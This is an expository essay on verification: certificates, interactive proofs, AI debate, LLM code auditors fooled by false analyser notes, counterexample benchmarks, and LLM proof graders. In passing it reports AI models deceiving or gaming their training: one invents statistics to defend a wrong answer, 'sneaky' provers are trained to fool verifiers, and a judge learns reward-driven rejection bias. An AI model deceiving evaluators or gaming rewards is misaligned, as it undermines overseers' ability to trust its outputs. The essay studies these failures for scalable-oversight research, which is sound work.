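Computer scientists describe the difference between proving a claim and refuting it in terms of *certificates*, which are short pieces of evidence that are quick to check. Suppose a university must fit 100 exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. There are $3^{100}$ ways to assign the slots, or about $5\times10^{47}$, so a timetable that works may be very hard to find. But once someone has found one, it is a certificate that the exams can be scheduled, because a sceptic can quickly check each student's exams for clashes.

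*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a proof whose length and checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does some timetable avoid all clashes?" is in NP. *coNP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a certificate. "Does every timetable contain a clash?" is in coNP, because one clash-free timetable proves that the answer is "no".

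It is less clear what could convince a sceptic that no timetable works. Sometimes the reason is short, as when every two of four exams have a student in common, so three slots can't hold them. But many impossible cases contain no such group of four and are impossible because of how all the exams constrain one another. A sceptic could go through all $3^{100}$ assignments, but nobody knows a kind of certificate that is short in every impossible case.

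Some other negative claims do have short certificates. For example, we can show that 8,051 has no factor between 2 and 80 by noting that it equals $83\times97$ and that both of these numbers are prime. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) mention a case from convex optimisation, where a *dual certificate* efficiently confirms, without comparing every alternative, that a proposed solution is the best possible.

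If every question in coNP had short certificates for "yes" as well as "no", NP and coNP would be the same. Most researchers expect that they differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof that they differ would also settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, where *P* is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly. If P equalled NP, a computer could answer the timetable question quickly, whether the answer was "yes" or "no".

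The AI results of 2026 have not settled P versus NP. OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture concerns how well a fast program can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. It leaves P versus NP open, as thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have each since produced a proof on VP versus VNP, a related algebraic question. A Romanian news report on those results, *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, still lists P versus NP as unsolved, though the computer scientist Scott Aaronson now thinks a solution may be near.

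One result from the October release does change what is known about certificates. Take equations built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, and ask whether fractions can satisfy them. Any solution is a certificate for "yes", such as $x=3$ and $y=5$ for $y^2=x^3-2$. As Leech and colleagues describe, OpenAI's model proved that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every such equation. (Mathematicians had known the same about whole-number solutions since 1970.) It follows that for any kind of certificate a computer can reliably check, some equations without a solution have no certificate, however long. Otherwise a computer could answer the question for every equation by searching through all the fractions and all possible certificates side by side, because one of the two searches would always succeed.

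### Convincing someone without a certificate

An evaluator who can ask questions may be able to check a claim even if it has no known short certificate. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed this in 1986 with a protocol for comparing graphs.

A *graph* is a set of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other, and such a renaming is a certificate that they are isomorphic. Showing that they are not isomorphic requires ruling out every renaming, and for 20 dots there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$. A difference in the number of lines would immediately prove that two graphs are not isomorphic, but difficult pairs match on all such simple features.

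In the protocol, a *prover* with great computing power claims that two graphs are not isomorphic, and a *verifier* with little power checks the claim:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier renames the dots of that graph at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. The verifier compares the answer with the coin, then starts again with a new toss and a new renaming, 20 times in all.

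A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, with two lines at every dot. However the verifier scrambles the dots' names, a prover who follows the lines will find either one loop of six or two loops of three, and so will answer correctly every time.

Now suppose the prover is lying and both graphs are hexagons. A randomly renamed copy of one looks exactly like a randomly renamed copy of the other, so the prover can't tell how the coin fell and has to guess. Each guess has a one-half chance of being right, so the chance of 20 correct guesses is $1/2^{20}$, about one in a million.

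That figure is the false acceptance rate, not the probability that the claim is false after 20 correct answers. An honest and able prover always passes, so the likelihood ratio is $2^{20}$, slightly over a million. A verifier who began at odds of 1,000 to 1 against the claim would end at about 1,000 to 1 in favour.

The protocol works only if the coin toss is hidden from the prover, who could otherwise pass every round even if the graphs were isomorphic. A record of the session would convince only the person who tossed the coin, since anyone could write out 20 coin tosses with 20 matching answers. A wrong answer shows only that this prover failed to tell the graphs apart, not that they are isomorphic.

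In 1990 computer scientists found protocols of this general kind for every question in coNP, including whether every possible exam timetable contains a clash. The verifier's part stays easy, but the prover may need an enormous amount of computation, so the protocols help only when the prover can work out the answer.

### Whether lying is cheaper than refuting

The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini remarked in 2013 that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, cite this as a risk of AI-written research papers, which could appear faster than anyone can refute them. Three premises support the remark:

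1. A speaker who does not care about the truth can make a claim without doing any research.
2. A critic has to find out what is true and then explain it to people who have already heard the claim.
3. The speaker loses little when a critic refutes one claim, and can simply make another.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, based their 2018 paper *AI Safety via Debate* on a thesis that appears to be the opposite. They proposed that two AI systems should argue for opposite answers before a human judge, and claimed that in such a debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". This needs four premises:

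1. The case for a false answer contains a false statement somewhere.
2. The opponent is about as capable as the liar and can find that statement.
3. The opponent can narrow the dispute to a point that the judge is able to check.
4. A debater whom the opponent catches in a falsehood loses the debate, and so cannot drop the point and carry on.

Both theses can be true because Brandolini compared the effort of *making* a false claim with the effort of refuting it, while Irving and colleagues focused on the effort of *defending* such a claim against an informed opponent.

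In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model supported a wrong answer about a long passage with a sentence of made-up economic statistics. To refute the statistics, an evaluator working alone would have to show within three minutes that no line of the passage contained them, which is a claim about every line. In a debate, an opponent could ask which line they came from. The model would then have to prove that some line contained them. One quotation would be enough, but the model could not provide one because the statistics were not in the passage.

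Brandolini's thesis is therefore likely to hold when nobody can make the speaker produce evidence, when the critic starts out knowing no more than the audience, or when the speaker loses nothing by being refuted. Many public arguments meet all three conditions. An AI system that sends a user a long answer, with nobody to contest it, meets at least two.

The thesis of Irving and colleagues fails if any of its premises is false. The opponent may be unable to find the flaw, as with a long proof in which every step looks plausible. The decisive fact may be unavailable, such as what two people said in private. Or the opponent may find the flaw but be unable to explain it in terms the judge understands. Researchers have used experiments with human and AI judges to try to measure how often these problems occur in practice.

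### AI auditors that check alarms and accept assurances

Even an easy refutation does no good if nobody attempts it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models C and C++ code and asked whether each piece contained a security flaw. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. The researchers took pairs of functions, one with a known flaw and one with the flaw fixed, and falsified some of the notes. A *false assurance* stated that a flawed function contained the safety check it lacked, and a *false alarm* stated that a repaired function lacked a check it contained.

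One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 78 of 97 false alarms (80%) but only 23 of 83 false assurances (28%). Those counts come from searching the answers for certain phrases, which missed some disputes. Two AI annotators put the rates at 70–81% for false alarms and 43–50% for false assurances, so the gap was probably smaller than in the raw counts, though still large.

Compared with true notes about the same operations, the false assurances cut the share of flawed functions that the model caught from 75% to 64%. But the false alarms raised the share of repaired functions that it correctly judged safe from 67% to 79%. Liu and Gao propose that a note claiming that a check is missing leads the model to look for the check and find it, whereas a note claiming that the check is present leads it to stop looking.

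The logic of the claims might also explain the gap. A reader can refute "there is no check" by finding one, but refuting "there is a check" means establishing that none exists, which can require examining the whole function. The researchers made the second kind of refutation easier by citing a particular line in each false assurance. In one example, the line that supposedly tested a value only ended the function with an error code.

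To separate the two explanations, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat in separate calls to check every claim against the code. It refuted 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances, so the gap almost disappeared. Some difference remained among the 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, where the model refuted every false claim for 48 of the repaired functions but only 36 of the flawed ones. The original gap seems to come mostly from a failure to check the claims and partly from the difficulty of the task.

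In the same check, the model refuted concerns about missing checks more readily than assurances, but its refutations of assurances were much stronger evidence. It refuted 76% of false assurances and 2% of true ones, so a refutation was about 38 times as likely if the assurance was false (a likelihood ratio of 38). That ratio is rough because the 2% represents only about four claims. The model also refuted 45% of true concerns, so a refutation was only about 1.8 times as likely if the concern was false.

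Six of seven further models showed the same asymmetry. Across the seven, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 11 percentage points on average, relative to true notes, while false alarms moved verdicts away from "vulnerable" by 6 points. Among the models Liu and Gao had tested earlier, qwen-plus showed the reverse, disputing false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

Telling a model in the audit prompt to treat assurances as unverified helped at first, but the benefit did not replicate on new code. A separate checking step worked better, in which the model received a list of the claims the code contradicted. With this list, deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances rose from 54% to 66% on functions it had not seen before. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and could have been due to chance.

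Zhou and colleagues found a different asymmetry when they had 15 language models, modest by today's standards, judge one another's answers. On harder problems the models accepted fewer of the correct answers, but the number of wrong answers they rejected did not change consistently. Wrong answers were harder to reject when a stronger model had written them.

### How well AI systems find counterexamples

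Programming contests are convenient for measuring the ability to refute claims. Sinha and colleagues treat a claim as a statement that a conclusion holds for every input satisfying some condition. A counterexample must satisfy the condition and make the conclusion false. If the claim is that a program solves a contest problem, a counterexample is an input that obeys the problem's rules and makes the program give a wrong answer. A computer can check both requirements if it has a correct program for comparison.

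Sinha and colleagues collected 324 incorrect programs from the contest site Codeforces and asked the leading models of early 2025 to find an input that makes each one fail. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on fewer than 9% of the programs, even when it could run code. The researchers estimated from contest ratings that o3-mini could solve about 48% of the problems, and they concluded that refuting a solution can be harder than producing one.

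That comparison is not fully direct, because the 48% is an estimate and the researchers chose incorrect programs that were hard to break. They gave priority to programs that had passed all the original tests, and removed 58 that random inputs could defeat. Still, o3-mini broke only 9.3% of the programs even when it could see a correct solution. In another set-up, models wrote a slow but simple program and searched for inputs on which its output differed from the incorrect program's. About a third of these searches ended with an invalid counterexample, usually because the model's simple program was wrong.

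Newer models do far better. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test of the same skill, and *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models on it and on programs from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. With one attempt per program and no ability to run code, Claude Opus 4.8 broke 75.7% of all the faulty programs and the best model broke 81.5%. These test sets differ from that of Sinha and colleagues, but each includes programs that passed the standard tests before a person found an input that broke them. The best models of early 2025 broke about 4% of such programs in Sinha and colleagues' set, while Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67% of those in the newer one.

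This progress may have come partly from the fact that counterexamples are easy to train on, because a computer can check each one. Deng and colleagues trained a fairly small model, ARBITER, to judge programs and break the faulty ones, and its success rate rose from 40.6% to 62.7%. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes an AI agent that searches for inputs that break faulty programs in a similar setting. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) applies the idea to mathematics. One model looks for a counterexample, a second writes a formal proof that it works, and training improved both.

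Deng and colleagues also had to account for the difference between proving and refuting when they trained ARBITER. In a trial run, they rewarded the model only for a correct verdict. Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, it learned to favour rejection and almost stopped running tests. They then gave a correct rejection only 0.05 of a possible 1 point, and added 0.75 if the model supplied an input that really broke the program. They could not require similar evidence for an acceptance, because a correct program has no failing input. A correct acceptance therefore earned the full point, even if the model had guessed.

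ARBITER also sometimes showed that a program was faulty without correctly explaining why. Three competitive programmers reviewed 400 of its diagnoses. The accompanying input broke the program in 71.6% of cases where the diagnosis was correct, and in 10.3% of cases where it was wrong or empty.

In research mathematics, AI systems seem to produce more general arguments than counterexamples. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. The rest were general arguments, some of which also disproved the claim they addressed.

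That share does not show which task is easier for AI, because it also depends on how many open conjectures are false. If one in five is false, and each false one has a counterexample that the system can find, a system that refuted conjectures as easily as it proved them would produce about the same share.

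## Checking an argument in parts

An evaluator who cannot follow a whole argument may still be able to check parts of it. Suppose a language model draws up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no clashes. The organiser does not have time to check every session, but can check whether one speaker, Lee, has two sessions that overlap. If Lee's panel begins halfway through Lee's keynote, the claim is false and the organiser can stop checking. If Lee's sessions do not overlap, the organiser still knows very little about whether other speakers have clashes.

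Zhang and colleagues, who use this example, work out how many such checks would justify accepting the claim. Their protocol takes its form from interactive proofs like the graph test in the previous section, but its verifier is a person who can make mistakes. It runs as follows:

1. The claim and the records it refers to stay fixed. If the model changes its answer, a new review begins.
2. The evaluator picks a check, and the model supplies the details that the check needs, such as the two timetable entries for Lee.
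3. The evaluator carries out the check. If it fails, the evaluator rejects the claim.
4. If it passes, the evaluator adds to a running value of the evidence, and accepts the claim once that value reaches a threshold set in advance.
5. Otherwise the evaluator picks another check, up to a limit of $T$ rounds. A review that uses up its rounds without reaching the threshold ends in rejection.

The evaluator can also ask for clarification, which uses up a round and adds no evidence. A rejection at the end of step 5 means only that there was too little evidence to accept the claim, which may still be true.

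### The two guarantees

Let $q$ be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check that the evaluator carries out correctly, and let $c$ be a lower limit on the chance that the evaluator does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every slip by the evaluator lets a false claim pass. The chance that a false claim passes one round is then at most

$$\bar q = 1-c\,(1-q)$$

The evidence value $M$ starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$, and a failed check sets it to zero. The evaluator accepts the claim when $M$ reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest tolerable risk of accepting a false claim. For a 5% risk, the threshold is 20.

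The first guarantee is that if the claim is false,

$$P(\text{accept})\le\delta$$

whatever the model says. The reason is the same one that stops gamblers from beating a fair casino. When the claim is false, $M$ grows by a factor of $1/\bar q$ with probability at most $\bar q$, and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it never rises above its starting value of 1. Someone who starts with £1 and plays only games that don't favour the player has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20.

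This guarantee requires limits $q$ and $c$ that hold after every possible dialogue, including one in which the model words its answers so that the evaluator makes a mistake. It doesn't require an honest model or independent rounds. A success rate averaged over many people or tasks isn't enough to establish such a limit, and Zhang and colleagues offer no way to get one from free conversation.

The second guarantee covers true claims. Let $a_m$ be a lower limit on the chance that the model answers adequately in round $m$, and let $K$ be the number of rounds that an error-free review needs to reach the threshold. Then

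$$P(\text{accept})\ge\prod_{m=1}^{K}a_m c_m$$

This one does depend on the model, which must be honest and must answer adequately at the rates given by the $a_m$. It also requires that $K$ be at most $T$, and that a true claim always pass when the answer is adequate and the evaluator makes no mistake.

### Why some checks are worth far more than others

Suppose the claim about the schedule consists of 20 separate requirements, exactly one of which fails. Checking one requirement at random finds the fault with probability 1/20. After $n$ such checks, the fault remains undetected with probability $(19/20)^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n=59$. Checking each requirement once would find the fault for certain in at most 20 checks. Random checking is less efficient because it often repeats requirements that have already been checked.

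Longer reviews are also more likely to reject true claims. If the evaluator errs on 3% of checks, and any error on a true claim causes it to be rejected, a true claim passes all 59 checks with probability $0.97^{59}$, or 17%.

Both problems are smaller if a false claim breaks several requirements at once. The table gives how many correctly performed checks are needed to reduce false acceptance to 5% or less. It also shows how often a true claim passes that many checks when the evaluator errs on 3% of them.

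| Requirements broken, out of 20 | Checks needed, repeats allowed | True claim survives | Checks needed, no repeats | True claim survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 17% | 19 | 56% |
| 2 | 29 | 41% | 16 | 61% |
| 5 | 11 | 72% | 9 | 76% |
| 10 | 5 | 86% | 4 | 89% |

If $f$ of $k$ pieces are bad, an evaluator who examines $r$ different pieces misses all the bad ones with probability $\binom{k-f}{r}/\binom{k}{r}$. The figures without repeats use this formula. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) also uses it, but for checkers that regenerate random segments of a text to see whether a particular model wrote it. Their results are not evidence of whether the text is correct.

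Evaluators lose some true claims because they reject at the first failed check. Most people would look again at a check that failed. If the evaluator rejects only when the same check fails twice, and the slips are independent, a true claim survives 59 checks about 95% of the time. However, the evaluator then misses a real fault about 6% of the time when checking the relevant requirement, instead of 3%. The slips may well not be independent, because a confusing record can mislead the same person twice.

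Longer lists of requirements take more checks. Zhang and colleagues consider a ten-session schedule with 100 requirements and an evaluator who performs 90% of checks correctly. Even if every check is chosen at random, the evaluator needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5% threshold. If the evaluator chooses at random only a fifth of the time and otherwise follows up on whatever looks suspicious, the number rises to 1,663. The follow-up questions may well be more useful in practice, but they provide no guaranteed evidence because the model's answers can steer them away from the fault.

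A good check is one that a single error is likely to disturb wherever the error lies. Freivalds' test, published in 1977, does this for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the claim is that multiplying matrices $A$ and $B$ gives $C$. For example, a model might offer

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

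where the 51 should be 50. The evaluator tosses a coin for each column to get a list $t$ of zeros and ones, then compares $A(Bt)$ with $Ct$. If $t=(0,1)$, then $Bt=(6,8)$ and $A(Bt)=(22,50)$, but $Ct=(22,51)$, so the claim is false. If $t=(1,0)$, both sides come to $(19,43)$ and the error stays hidden. Of the four possible lists, the two that end in 1 expose it.

The test exposes an error at least half the time for matrices of any size. Let $D=AB-C$ and suppose that its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is not zero. Fix every coin toss except the one for column $k$. Changing that toss from 0 to 1 changes the $j$th entry of $Dt$ by $D_{jk}$, so the entry can't be zero both times, and at least one of the two outcomes reveals the error.

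After five rounds, a false claim has at most a $1/2^5$ chance of passing, or about 3%. An evaluator who errs on 3% of checks still accepts a true claim 86% of the time. The test also saves work on large matrices. With 1,000 rows and columns, direct multiplication takes about two billion additions and multiplications, while five rounds of the test take about 30 million.

Likelihood ratios allow the two kinds of check to be compared. Suppose each check has a 3% chance of a slip, which can reject a true claim or accept a false one. Five rounds of Freivalds' test then accept at least 86% of true claims and at most 3.6% of false ones, so the likelihood ratio for an acceptance is at least 24. The schedule with one broken requirement now needs 61 random checks instead of 59, and its guaranteed ratio is only about 3. Checking each of the 20 requirements once gives a ratio of 18.

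Algebra offers many more checks like Freivalds'. Two different cubic polynomials can agree at no more than three values of $x$. If a model expands $(x+1)(x-2)(x+3)$ wrongly into another cubic, trying one random whole number from 1 to 100 exposes the mistake at least 97% of the time. An ordinary prose argument doesn't spread its errors this way, so one bad inference on page 7 leaves the other pages unchanged. The PCP theorem, proved in 1992, shows that a sufficiently formal proof can always be rewritten to spread its errors, though nobody writes explanations for people in that form. A verifier who reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols of the rewritten proof detects a false claim at least half the time.

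*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) runs into the same obstacle in a more general setting. It gives protocols by which a single AI system can prove the result of a long computation that sometimes consults an outside source, such as human judgment or the web. The protocols work if the result would stay the same even with a small fraction of the source's answers wrong. They also work if the source's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, because an error then shows up almost everywhere. Neither condition covers a conclusion that depends on one doubtful fact among thousands.

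Even a good local check helps only if it is easier than checking everything at once. Zhang and colleagues compare five rounds of Freivalds' test with direct multiplication of two 20-by-20 matrices, giving both methods the same total effort and dividing it between the rounds in Freivalds' test. Under their assumptions about human error, the false acceptance rate is below 3.3% for the five rounds and below 6.2% for direct multiplication. But when they assume that direct multiplication is half as demanding, its upper limit falls to 3.4% and it accepts more true claims than the five rounds do. They chose the numbers for illustration, so the comparison shows what splitting has to achieve but doesn't measure how people perform.

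### Simulations with AI verifiers

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with two language models and no human verifiers, using a looser procedure from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). One model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five sub-claims. The other, the verifier, accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the sub-claim that looks weakest. An acceptance counts only if the first model never changed its answer. Neither guarantee applies, because the verifier has no prescribed checks or evidence threshold and can accept without challenging any sub-claim.

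The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and from the harder Humanity's Last Exam.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 | 1.5 |
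| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 | 2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 | 0.8 |

The ratios of 12 and 1.5 rest on very few wrong answers. Still, the same pair of Claude models gave useful verdicts on the first set and useless ones on the second, where the verifier accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones. This is probably because the verifier didn't know enough to tell a good reply from a bad one.

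In a further test, the researchers told Sonnet the right answer and had it defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 such defences (6%), or 18 of 198 (9%) when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's own mistakes on the same questions. That 15% represents only seven accepted mistakes, too few to be sure of the difference, but a difference is plausible because questions that the prover gets wrong are probably hard for the verifier too, whereas staged lies also cover easy questions. Tests with staged lies may therefore overstate how well a verifier catches real mistakes.

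### When the fault lies between the pieces

A failed check of the schedule refutes the claim itself, provided the check was carried out correctly, whereas a bad step in an argument refutes only the argument, whose conclusion may still be true. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports experiments with small models trained on artificial school-level maths problems, in which 31.6% of the correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid working. An evaluator who rejected every answer with a faulty step would have rejected all of those correct answers.

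Splitting an argument into parts can also hide its flaws. William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), using Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, then supported the claim with sub-claims and each sub-claim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Each judge saw one step without the rest of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the argument was accepted only if all its steps were.

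The experiment covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. With the most favourable rule for combining the judgments, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 10. But the researchers picked that rule after seeing the data. A more ordinary rule, which passed a step if about three-quarters of its judges thought the step was probably true, accepted half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones, a ratio of around 1.5. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing claims, even false ones. Splitting arguments more finely brought no clear benefit. A shorter version of each argument, with quotations attached directly to the main claim, did almost as well under its own best rule.

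In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges failed to notice that necessary evidence was missing. In one, the main claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Each looked acceptable, but the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The second expert could not point this out because rebuttals had to be quotations, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing.

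In another case, the claim was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations that called them "kids" and "brats". The full review showed that they were older, but the evidence was scattered over several paragraphs. The same problem affected true claims. A reviewer can spend a whole paragraph showing that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence, and a judge who sees only short extracts will find the case weak.

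In the terms of Zhang and colleagues, these arguments lacked a useful value of $q$. The organiser can catch a false schedule by checking each requirement on its own, because the schedule must break at least one. But every step in an argument for a false claim about a review may look right in isolation, so a judge who sees only single steps could pass them all without making a mistake. Ought used very small arguments written by its own staff, and hoped that larger trees and rebuttals in the critic's own words would help.

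### Training models to write checkable solutions

If the evaluator can't get better at checking, training might make the model's writing easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this with a language model on school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they instead rewarded the model only for correct answers, it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its text later became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging it.

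Their remedy was a game played in repeated rounds. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model then played either a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scored as convincing, or a sneaky role, in which it was rewarded for incorrect ones that scored as convincing. The next verifier trained on these solutions, which made it harder to fool.

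Seventy-five people made about 16,000 judgments of the solutions. By the end of training, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and far more often correct, so what worked on a small verifier also worked on people. This apparently held for the sneaky solutions too, which people found harder to catch as training went on, but that result comes from a pilot study with ten raters and acknowledged design flaws.

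The method has two main drawbacks. It needs a known correct answer for every training problem, so people who use it on questions that nobody can answer have to hope that the habit of writing clearly carries over. It also made the model less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the original model was about 60% correct, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right.

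Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a checkable form while keeping its answer. In tests with small and rather old models, the translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time and the solver's own 57.0%, against 22.3% for their version of the older method. A translator that had to make every answer convincing would argue for whatever answer it was given, as DeepSeek V3 did when it defended R1's exam answers. Kim and Lee therefore penalised the translator during training when it wrote a convincing solution for a wrong answer. They didn't test whether people find the translated solutions easier to check.

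Ordinary progress in AI doesn't seem to make explanations easier to check. Roytburg (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models unfinished reasoning from 12 stronger ones and measured how much it helped them complete the task. The reasoning of the best-performing models helped least. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested more directly whether an explanation helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. As two small models went through the stages of their training, their accuracy rose steeply while the usefulness of their explanations hardly changed. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have less useful explanations, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. This could be partly a selection effect, since a strong model gets only the harder questions wrong, and errors on those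 are harder to see.

Most of that work used AI models as raters, and they agreed only moderately with people. In a smaller test by Zhu and colleagues, 19 students judged maths answers correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. With about 150 judgments in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Changing the layout of an explanation has had mixed effects. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people the same solutions, some with a planted error, in six formats. People preferred the formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into sub-problems, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. They also mistook correct solutions for wrong ones more often in the formats they preferred. *Improving Human Verification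 of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people checked solutions faster and more accurately when they could work through them interactively than when they read ordinary text.

Zhu and colleagues found that adding information from outside an explanation reliably helped raters catch errors, while rewording the explanation or adding suitably cautious language did not. For maths problems, they had the model compare its solution with other attempts at the same question and rewrite the explanation to show any inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of an external fact-check.

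## AI models as judges of proofs

An *AI grader* is an AI model that someone has asked to judge whether an argument is correct. Developers use graders to score answers during training and to check far more proofs than people could read. (AI models can also judge debates between other models, which is a separate use.)

A model grading a proof always receives the problem and the proposed solution. It may also receive a *reference solution*, which is known to be correct, and a *marking scheme*, which lists the points for each part of a solution. The model usually has instructions to act as an expert marker and explain its verdict. Depending on the prompt, it gives one overall judgment, awards points for each item in the scheme, or checks every step.

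An AI grader's verdict on the same proof can change from one run to the next, so developers often run the grader several times and pool the results. They may average the grades, take the most common one, or accept a proof only if every run accepts it. Suppose a grader accepts a flawed proof 30% of the time and a sound one 90% of the time. If the runs were independent, a rule requiring three acceptances would accept only 2.7% of flawed proofs, but it would also accept only 73% of sound ones. If the grader makes the same mistake on every run, more runs won't correct it.

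A grader without a reference solution has to judge whether each step of a proof holds, which is usually harder than comparing the proof with one that works. Anyone judging a new claim has to do the same.

### Comparing graders with expert markers

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, compared grading with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions of varying quality. The most common errors were logical gaps and misapplied theorems. Two experts used the reference solution and marking scheme to grade every solution from 0 to 7, then settled their disagreements and agreed on a grade for each. Twenty AI models graded the same solutions with the same material, and 14 of them also graded without it.

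To measure agreement, the researchers used *quadratic weighted kappa*:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,E_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{(i-j)^2}{49}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of solutions that got grade $i$ from one marker and grade $j$ from the other. $E_{ij}$ is the expected number if the second marker's grades were shuffled at random among the solutions. The weights make a four-point disagreement count 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

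For example, suppose an expert gives four solutions 0, 2, 5 and 7 points, and a grader gives them 1, 2, 7 and 7. The squared differences average 1.25. Pairing the two sets of grades at random would give an average of 15.5, so kappa is $1-1.25/15.5$, or 0.92. A grader that gave every solution 7 points would match the expert on one of the four, but its kappa would be 0, because shuffling identical grades doesn't change the average squared difference.

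The two experts' kappa was 0.76. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within a point of each other on 85%. No model matched them. The best kappa was 0.69 with the reference material, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 0.53 without it, from GPT-5 Mini. Both models' grades were averaged over 16 attempts.

With only 48 solutions, the gap between 0.69 and 0.76 could be due to chance. But the comparison probably favours the models, because their kappa measures agreement with the experts' settled grade, which should be easier to match than one marker's first grade. There is no comparable human figure for the 0.53 because the experts never graded without the marking scheme. Stronger models were also available by late 2026.

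### With and without the marking scheme

The table shows results for eight of the models, averaged over single attempts. A positive average error means the model gave more points than the experts did.

| Model | Kappa with reference material | Kappa without | Average error with | Average error without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (reasoning on) | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
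| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (reasoning on) | 0.51 | 0.50 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | +1.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.18 | +2.9 | +1.0 |

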